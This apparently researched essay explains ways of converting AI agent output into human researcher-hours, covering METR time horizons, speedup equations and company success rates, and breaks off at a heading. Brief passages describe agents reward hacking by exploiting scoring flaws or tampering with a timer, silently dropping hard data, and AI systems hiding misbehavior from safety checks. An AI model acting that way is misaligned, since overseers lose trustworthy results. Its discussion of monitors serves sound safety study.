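# Converting AI agent output into human-researcher equivalents

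## What it means to count AI work in researcher-hours

AI companies now give part of their own research to AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that receives a goal and works toward it in steps. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next one. This repeats until the program finishes or a person stops it. One researcher can run several agents at once, and an agent can start other agents to handle parts of its job. Companies, outside evaluators and forecasters often describe this work in human terms. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the company's use at 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, regardless of what the agent achieved.

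Most of what agents produce for researchers is code, but they also launch and watch experiments, analyze results and draft reports. OpenAI sorted the tokens (word fragments) its coding agents generated by research activity, using a list from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analyzing, to communicating the findings. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Some of this work leaves no finished product from which to count the hours saved. For example, several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents presumably saved people many hours there.

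Converting AI output into human units makes it easier to interpret. Raw counts are easy to collect, but few people know offhand how much research a billion tokens represents, whereas most have some feel for a week of a colleague's time. Human units could also help predict how an agent will perform. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, points out that if an agent's human-equivalent ability held steady across tasks, one could predict its performance on a new task without testing it on that task first.

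Forecasters also need a measure of AI labor, because their models of research progress take labor as an input. They could instead track how fast new AI systems improve, but METR (2026) notes that this measure always lags, because an improvement is visible only once a model has it. The same note warns that AI's contributions to research are hard to size against human effort, and that reports of them lean toward successes. Outsiders rely heavily on headline numbers because they have little other evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, on the grounds that the public cannot see inside the laboratories. When METR investigated how far AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most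 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The conversion matters most here for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. It is part of AI research and development, alongside the capabilities research that makes systems more powerful. OpenAI says one reason to build an automated AI researcher is that it could also do alignment research, but concedes that nobody can assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Whether it does depends partly on how much useful labor agents add to each. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track the automation of safety research and capabilities research separately. To judge when AI labor has become large enough to change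 the prospects of alignment research, we need a unit of measurement, and the obvious candidate is the human researcher.

### Three questions in one phrase

"Equivalent to N researchers" can refer to at least three quantities: the human hours the finished work would have taken, the increase in what the existing team achieves, or the number of people the team would have to hire to get the same result. A small invented example shows how these similar-sounding quantities can differ.

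A researcher works alone, 40 hours a week, and finishes one study a week. She spends half her time writing code and half choosing the question and making sense of the results. She then hands the coding to an agent. Its code is as good as hers, but instructing it and checking its work takes her 5 hours per study. A study now takes 25 hours of her time instead of 40, so she finishes 1.6 studies a week.

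A researcher who has an AI agent write her code completes 1.6 studies a week instead of one. Human task time is how long a person takes, or would take, to complete a task without AI. By this measure, the agent is worth 0.8 of a researcher, because the code for 1.6 studies would take her 32 hours of a 40-hour week. Measured by her output, which is 1.6 times what it was, the agent adds 0.6 of a researcher like her. The difference is the 8 hours a week she spends supervising it. If she instead hired help and only people new to the project were available, they might need 40 hours for code she would write in 20 and take up the same 5 hours of her time per study. Matching the agent would then take 64 hours of their work a week, or 1.6 hires.

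So the same agent, in the same week, is worth 0.6, 0.8 or 1.6 researchers, depending on the conversion. Each number is a valid *researcher-equivalent*, the number of human researchers whose output would match a given amount of AI work under a stated conversion. Reporting the number without the conversion is misleading.

The answers can differ much more for larger amounts of work. Human task time counts work whether or not anyone wanted it. If the agent also builds the researcher a dashboard that would have taken 30 hours by hand, and she looks at it twice, the total rises by 30 hours but her research hardly advances. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raises a similar objection to measuring either how much AI accelerates a company's current work or what fraction of the work AI does, because having AI changes which work the company takes on.

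Asking about the team's output avoids that problem, provided somebody measures the whole output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, observes that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa wants to measure *researcher uplift*, the factor by which one researcher's total effective output rises. In the example above it is 1.6, even though the researcher no longer writes any code.

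Hiring is the most intuitive of the three readings, but probably the least reliable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns against picturing a tenfold uplift as every researcher becoming a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. She instead pictures researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched such an uplift by hiring any number of people. This is an unmeasured judgment about how research teams scale, but if it is right, no number of hires is equivalent to a large uplift. OpenAI asked its staff a related hypothetical question, about giving up colleagues instead of hiring them. The median of 101 people surveyed would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The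 Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Confusing these readings can change a forecast. Anthropic estimated that productivity uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger than what it had observed for AI assistance to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this makes little sense if "productivity uplift" means something like each person working faster. It guesses that, on that reading, a factor of about 5 would double progress and a factor of 40 would do far more. The gap may come partly from a real disagreement about how research works and partly from using the same term for different quantities. Nobody can tell how much comes from the terminology until Anthropic says which quantity it measured.

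### What a conversion has to fix

Even after someone has picked one of the three questions, the number means little until they settle a few more things, including which human they have in mind. A *researcher-hour*, as used here, is one hour of work by a human researcher of a stated skill and familiarity with the project, without AI help. Both skill and familiarity need to be stated because an excellent engineer can be new to a project, and in the example a newcomer took twice as long as the person who knew the code. Published figures differ on this point. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes human professionals. OpenAI describes some of the tasks its agents can handle by how long a skilled researcher would need, but its statistics on agent use count any member of the research organization as a "researcher",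 including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The standard of completion matters just as much. Requiring code that a colleague would accept without changes is stricter than requiring code that runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. An evaluator with a laxer standard could have credited them with a fair number of researcher-hours.

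Two company figures from 2026, both in the Rundown AI's report, show how much the standards for counting AI work can differ. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded, without human intervention, at 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic reported that in August its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The two percentages are not comparable, because Anthropic's is a share of the company's work, weighted by human working time, and it allows for supervision that OpenAI's success rate excludes.

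The remaining question is whether to subtract the time people spend supervising the agent. OpenAI found that over a recent six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one *intervention*, meaning a human correction or redirection of the agent during the task. Crediting an agent with six full hours for a six-hour task leaves out the time a person spent intervening, writing instructions beforehand or reading the result afterwards. METR's review recommends counting all costs where possible, including those of running the experiments, and describes one benchmark whose designers add the time experts spend reviewing and reworking a model's output. It seems hard to defend leaving supervision out of any figure meant to show what a team gains. Leaving it out is fine for a figure meant only to describe the size of the finished tasks, as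 long as whoever publishes the figure says so.

### Well-specified and open-ended tasks

Every item in the previous paragraphs is easier to settle for some tasks than for others. A *well-specified task* has a clear goal and an agreed, easy way to check that it is done. An engineering example is making a data-loading program run twice as fast without changing its output, which can be checked in minutes with a timer and an automatic comparison. An example from alignment research is using several thousand records of agents at work, already labeled honest or cheating by people, to build a monitor that catches 95% of the cheating and raises a false alarm on no more than 1% of the honest records. The labeling took a lot of human effort, but scoring a new monitor against labeled records its builder has never seen then takes almost none.

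In an *open-ended task*, somebody has to work out or judge the goal, the method or the standard of success along the way. Redesigning a laboratory's experiment-scheduling system to cope with next year's research is an open-ended engineering task, because nobody yet knows what that research will demand and any design will be more convenient for some groups than for others. A harder example, from alignment, is finding out whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when nobody is testing it. Researchers have to decide what would count as evidence, and reasonable people disagree about that. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system's attempts to hide misbehavior make it hard to tell whether safety is improving, and they suggest that safety may therefore be harder to accelerate than capabilities.

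Whether a task is well-defined or open-ended is separate from whether it is engineering or research, the two broad categories into which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model. It is also separate from how long the task takes. OpenAI's "automated research intern", a goal the company said it had reached by September 2026, carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Choosing which of two odd results to follow up can be thoroughly open-ended even if it takes an experienced researcher only ten minutes.

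Alignment research contains both well-specified and open-ended tasks, often within one project. The monitor task above is well specified, but it is part of an open-ended one, because someone first had to decide what counts as cheating and whether the collected records resemble the cases that matter. A single researcher-equivalent for "alignment research" is therefore suspect. Agents may do a great deal of the scored work and little of the rest, and OpenAI's own staff criticized the agents' research judgment in interviews summarized by the Rundown AI.

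### An invented week

Conversion methods are easier to compare when they are applied to the same example. The team-week below is invented, but two of its proportions follow OpenAI's published figures. The success rate matches the October estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks, and the ratio of agent running time to human working time matches the August figure.

| The team-week | Invented figure |
|---|---|
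| Human researchers | 10, working 40 hours each (400 hours) |
| Tasks delegated to agents | 200 |
| Estimated human task time | 3 hours per task |
| Tasks that succeed unaided | 46% |
| Human time for instructing and checking | half an hour per task |
| Total agent running time | 1,240 hours |
| Tokens generated | 120 million |

The half hour applies to every task, including those that fail, and is part of the team's 400 hours. The 3 hours are an estimate, because nobody timed a person doing these tasks. The table doesn't show how many of the tasks the team would have done without agents, how useful a failed attempt is, or what share of the work is well-specified. Real reports often omit the same information. Each conversion method below uses this week as its input and adds a separate assumption for any fact it needs that the table lacks.

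## Time horizons: stating an agent's ability as a length of human work

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known way of expressing AI ability in human units. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a statistical model predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Human time is used here as a measure of task difficulty.

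### How METR measures a horizon

The method starts with a collection of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has since enlarged the suite to 228. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a program that does it, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt, so the tasks are almost necessarily well specified.

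METR measures human task time by paying people to do the tasks and timing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. On most of the longer tasks, they earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make its task times about 25% longer.

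Next, the agent attempts every task in six independent runs (the original paper used about eight). Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Where scoring produces a number, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, here falling from near 100% success on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. If t is the human task time, the predicted success rate p is

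p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives each agent its own h, which is the 50% horizon because p is one half when t equals h, and its own β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve with logarithms. Doubling a task's length lowers an agent's odds of success by the same factor whether the task goes from one hour to two or from ten to twenty. The fit gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that a dozen variations on a crossword puzzle don't count as a dozen independent tests.

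The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### Published horizons and their growth

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR later put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, and says the uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions. The intervals come from resampling tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time, so they mainly show how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

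In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. Even in late 2025, according to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered for the best models. With so few long tasks, small changes move the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Better results on short tasks can also lower the horizon. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks had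 been flattening the curve.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

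The human times are least reliable for these long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. Most of the longer tasks are in that group. METR's March analysis found that 80% of such estimates lie within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. The longest times in any noisy collection tend to be overestimates, which would inflate the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that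 accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%.

The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November 2026 update. Many errors in the horizons have little effect on the trend. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, for example, every model's horizon rises together and the slope stays about the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor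 of 2.3. The doubling time could still be off if METR tended to get stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A forecaster mostly needs the slope. Anyone converting this week's agent work into researcher-hours needs the level, which is the shakier of the two.

### Three-hour tasks on the curve

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These figures are close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is a little over an hour according to METR's March analysis. The formula for the 80% horizon gives (1/4)^(1/β) = 70/720, so β is about 0.59. A three-hour task is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and (1/4)^0.59 is about 0.44. The predicted success rate is therefore 1/(1 + 0.44), or about 70%.

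This success rate is an average over different tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate close to it. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task will therefore help less often than a 70% success rate suggests.

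In the invented team-week, agents succeed unaided on 92 of their 200 three-hour tasks (46%), while the curve predicts about 140 successes. The table shows the same formula's results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Predicted success on the team's tasks |
|---|---|
| 12-hour horizon, 70 minutes at 80% | 70% |
| 80% horizon of 60 minutes instead of 70 | 68% |
| 9-hour horizon, 2 hours at 80% (close to METR's fit with perfect short-task results) | 73% |
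| 40-hour horizon, same β | 82% |
| 12-hour horizon, but METR's contractors would need 15 hours per task | 47% |
| 12-hour horizon, but METR's contractors would need 54 hours per task | 29% |

It matters a great deal whose three hours of work these are. The method of fitting the curve hardly matters at this length, and a more recent model only widens the gap.

METR's researcher-hours are those of a skilled newcomer, because its contractors had never seen the projects before. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the team's estimates refer to a member who knows the project, three of that person's hours could correspond to 15 to 54 of a contractor's. At 15 hours, the curve predicts 47%, which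 closes the gap to within a point. The team is invented, so such close agreement is a coincidence.

Messier work could explain the gap equally well. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features common in real work, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, and they judge that "write a good research paper" would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, so three more would lower a 70% success rate to about 46%. That estimate is based on agents from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better. Success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

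Either explanation alone would account for a low success rate at work, so a team can't tell from the rate which one is responsible. It could find out by timing a few newcomers on the delegated tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% success. Extrapolated METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one Naam derives from OpenAI's data on its researchers' own tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam infers the METR-style horizons from a general capability index rather than measuring them directly. Even so, reasonable changes of curve moved Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by no more than about a factor of two, so the choice of curve cannot explain most of a 33-fold difference. Differences in familiarity with the work might explain much of it, if the companies' estimates assume people who already know the work.

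Outside software, the gap can be larger still. METR's follow-up work found fairly similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks. In some collections of tasks, the time a human needs barely predicts whether a model succeeds. METR cites a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should track the hours it takes, and a model's success. A main author of the time-horizon paper says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

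### When people judge the whole result

METR's suite counts a task as done when the result passes an automatic test, a laxer standard than a colleague's approval. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, the software's maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, citing code quality and broken conventions. If half the successes in the worked example were also rejected, its 70% success rate would fall to 35%. That probably exaggerates how far agents fall short of humans, because maintainers also send back some of what people write, and some of the rejected changes may need only minor repairs.

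Training may widen the difference between the two standards. If software can grade a task automatically, developers can also use it for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check. So models get intensive practice on the kind of task that METR finds easiest to put in its suite. METR acknowledges that building gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance would require making more realistic training exercises than the AI companies do.

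Recent models have done poorly on tasks where only people can judge the result, as in the Epoch AI test mentioned earlier, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is a routine part of alignment research, so the evaluation-design result is more relevant here than another hour on the software horizon would be.

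### What the hours do not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes a human, not how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. The team-week's 1,240 hours of running time therefore can't be converted to or from a horizon.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do any job for a day. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no software can score. Some also need far more than 50% reliability. METR says that when failures are costly and hard to detect, automating a task becomes worthwhile at 98% reliability or more. The agent in the worked example has a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability, but the formula gives it a horizon of only about one minute at 98%. The one-minute figure is doubtful, since METR says it would need a far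 larger and cleaner task suite to measure horizons at 99%, but it shows how sharply the horizon shrinks when the work must be more reliable.

Finally, a horizon does not measure how much work an agent does. METR's definition treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that solves all of them may have the same horizon as one that nobody uses. To convert a horizon into time saved, one would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and rewriting on tasks of various lengths. In the team-week, instructing and checking take 100 hours, and a longer horizon would not necessarily halve that time. METR warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer.

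### Whether an hour means the same along the whole scale

METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human task time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. They let the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time bend to fit the data, rather than requiring a straight line.

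Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. To check that the bend was real, they repeatedly fitted the curves to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. On average, the bent curves did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

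The new method changes horizons most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely the GPT-4 generation. Some of their horizons move outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this criticism barely changes the prediction of about 70% success on three-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, and release dates play no part in fitting the curves. They also find that human time is, overall, a strong predictor of difficulty on METR's software tasks. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the result, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on software tasks than of the human time those tasks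 take. That is reassuring for someone tracking progress, but less so for someone who wants to convert ability into hours, because the reanalysis calls the hours into question.

There could be further flat or steep stretches for tasks longer than 30 hours, and a straight line would not show them. The "work week" reported for GPT-6 Astra is in that range. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that METR's tasks are representative and that its human times measure what they should, so the difference between a contractor and a maintainer is as much a problem for their horizons as for METR's.

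### Giving credit for partial progress

Pass-or-fail scoring gives an agent that almost reaches the pass mark the same zero as one that produces nothing, and it gives no extra credit to an agent that far exceeds the mark. METR's review of capability measures describes a continuous alternative, which keeps the agent's actual score and finds how much human effort it would take to match it. If s_A is the agent's score with a fixed budget and s_H(x) is the score people reach after effort x, the human-equivalent effort is the x at which s_H(x) = s_A.

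For example, suppose the task is to speed up a training program, and skilled people make it 1.2 times as fast after 2 hours of work, 1.5 times after 8 hours and 1.8 times after 20. An agent that makes it 1.5 times as fast has done the equivalent of 8 human hours. A second agent that reaches 1.8 is credited with 20 hours, and a third that reaches only 1.2 is credited with 2. With a pass mark of 1.5, the binary method would score the first two agents the same and give the third no credit.

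The review notes that the continuous method gets more information from each task. The method is also closer to a real conversion, since it assigns hours to a particular piece of work instead of describing a general level of ability. But it requires the whole curve of how people's scores improve over many hours, which costs more to measure than when they pass a single mark. Where a task can only be right or wrong, the human curve is a single step and the method adds nothing. If the agent scores higher than any human did, the curve has no matching point, and any number of hours is an extrapolation. The result also depends on how much computing the agent was allowed, which METR's related "expenditure horizon" addresses by comparing people and agents at equal cost.

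In the team-week, binary scoring gives zero to all 108 failed tasks. Partial scoring might give some of those attempts two-thirds of the credit, but a researcher who has to finish one of them would not necessarily save two of the three hours. She might save most of the time, or find it quicker to start again.

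## Crediting completed agent tasks with human hours

The most direct way to convert a week of agent work into researcher-hours is to list every task the team delegated and estimate how long each would have taken a person. The agents get credit for the estimated hours on the tasks they completed, minus the hours people spent instructing them and checking and fixing their work. Unlike a time horizon, which describes what an agent can do, this method tries to measure how much work agents did for one team.

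In the invented team-week, agents complete 46% of 200 tasks that would each take a human 3 hours, so the gross credit is 200 × 0.46 × 3 = 276 hours, or 6.9 researchers at 40 hours a week. Subtracting the 100 hours spent instructing and checking the agents leaves a net credit of 176 hours, or 4.4 researchers.

The net credit is also the time saved if the team finishes the whole list. By hand, the 200 tasks take 600 hours. With agents, they take 100 hours of supervision plus 324 hours to do the 108 failed tasks by hand, or 424 hours, which is 176 fewer. But the team has only 400 hours that week, so it can't finish the list even with agents. So the figure of 4.4 researchers measures the labor agents would save on the whole list, and the team gains that much only if the whole list was worth doing.

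### Kwa's speedup equation

Kwa, the METR researcher who wants to measure researcher uplift, has set out the same reasoning for a single coding task. The speedup is the time a person needs without AI divided by the expected time with it. If a person reads every line the agent writes, then

speedup = H / (P + G + C + fH)

H is the human task time, P is the time to write the prompt, and G is the time the agent takes to generate the code. C is the time a person spends checking the code and making minor revisions until it is as good as human-written code and no more likely to contain bugs. f is the fraction of attempts the person rejects outright. After a rejection, the person does the task by hand, which takes H.

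In the team-week, P and C total half an hour and f is 0.54. If researchers do other work while the agents run, G takes none of their time. The expected time per task is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours instead of 3, a speedup of 1.42 on the delegated tasks.

That assumption about G matters a lot because the agents run for 1,240 hours, or 6.2 hours per task. A researcher who waited for them to finish would need 8.32 hours per task, almost three times as long as doing the work by hand. Hardly anyone would work that way, and the wait would be shorter if several agents shared a task. But a researcher who needs one result before she can plan the next step will still lose some of that time. Kwa notes that the calculation changes when a person can work on many things at once.

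The second form is for people who no longer check everything and accept the risk:

speedup = H / (P + G + bB + fH)

Here b is the added probability of a bug compared with human-written code, and B is the average loss from a bug, including the time to fix it, lost revenue and harm to other projects. B can be larger than H. Suppose the team stops checking and spends only 10 minutes per task on instructions, but each task has an extra 5% chance of a bug that loses the team 20 hours. The team saves 20 minutes per task but loses an expected hour, so the speedup falls from 1.42 to 1.08. Skipping the checks would be worthwhile only if b were below about 1.7%.

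For ordinary software, b may already be that low. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude's code was roughly on par with human-written code at the company, after being somewhat worse in late 2025. Research code is riskier to leave unchecked, because a bug may produce a believable wrong result instead of a crash. For example, an agent assembling test data for the cheating monitor described earlier might drop the records that are hardest to read without reporting it. The monitor would then score better than it should, and the team might rely on that score for weeks.

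The third form covers tasks with a cheap automatic check:

speedup = H / (P + G + rB + fH)

Bugs now get through only when the agent reward hacks, meaning it passes the check without doing the task. This happens with probability r. For instance, an agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. Kwa expects P to be smaller here because the check helps the agent understand the task, and G to be smaller because many attempts can run in parallel.

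As agents become more reliable, a different term becomes the largest. The table applies the first form to the team's three-hour tasks, with G set to zero and supervision fixed at half an hour.

| Success rate | Expected time redoing failures | Instructing and checking | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.31 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% | 1.62 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.42 |
| 70% | 0.90 hours | 0.5 hours | 2.14 |
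| 90% | 0.30 hours | 0.5 hours | 3.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 hours | 6.00 |

At a 46% success rate, redoing failures takes up three quarters of the expected time, so a more reliable agent helps far more than faster checking. Above 83%, supervision takes more time than redoing failures. Even an agent that never fails gives a speedup of only 6 if each task needs half an hour of human attention. Cutting that to 10 minutes would raise the maximum speedup to 18. Kwa expects speedups above 5 on whole projects only where AI writes better code than people, where checking takes little effort and reward hacking is rare, or where prompting and generation are much faster than in his own work.

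### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has published the figures that fit this method best. For its September 2026 report, it had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. A second report in November used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

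At March's success rate, the hypothetical team would have earned a gross credit of 138 hours and a net credit of 38. The success rate doubles by October, but the net credit more than quadruples because the team spends 100 hours supervising at either rate. Near the break-even point, a small change in reliability can greatly change the number of researcher equivalents.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If a team learns which tasks agents get wrong and does those itself, the agents' success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. The team does save more time, but a forecaster who attributed the whole rise to better models would overestimate how much the models had improved.

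The rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. If all 200 of the team's tasks were monitoring tasks, at 3 hours each with half an hour of supervision, the net credit would be 374 hours, or 9.4 researchers. If they all involved writing serving code, it would be 50 hours, or 1.3 researchers. Applying OpenAI's 46% to a team with a different mix of work could therefore make the estimate badly wrong. The hours to credit for monitoring are also hard to estimate. A training run can last for days while the person in charge checks it only occasionally, and an estimate might count either the time spent checking or the length of the whole run.

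OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded without intervention, so they may have finished some of the other 75% of the serving-code tasks after a person stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), writing for the technology news site TechRadar, reports the 75% as a failure rate, which does not account for this possibility.

OpenAI's September success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and the chart of success over time omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the team's 46% had been calculated the same way, it would represent 69 successes among 150 tasks with a clear outcome. The net credit would then be between 107 hours (2.7 researchers) if the other 50 tasks all failed and 257 hours (6.4 researchers) if they all succeeded. The true figure is probably not at either end, but the unclear tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. A task is harder to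 classify when nobody can easily tell whether it is done, so the exclusion probably removes open-ended work more often than well-specified work.

OpenAI also tallies contributions to safety and alignment in workweeks. EconoTimes reports that this tally rose 77% from January through September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI describes the tally as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, so it isn't a credit for completed alignment work. The company links the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

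### The cost of interventions

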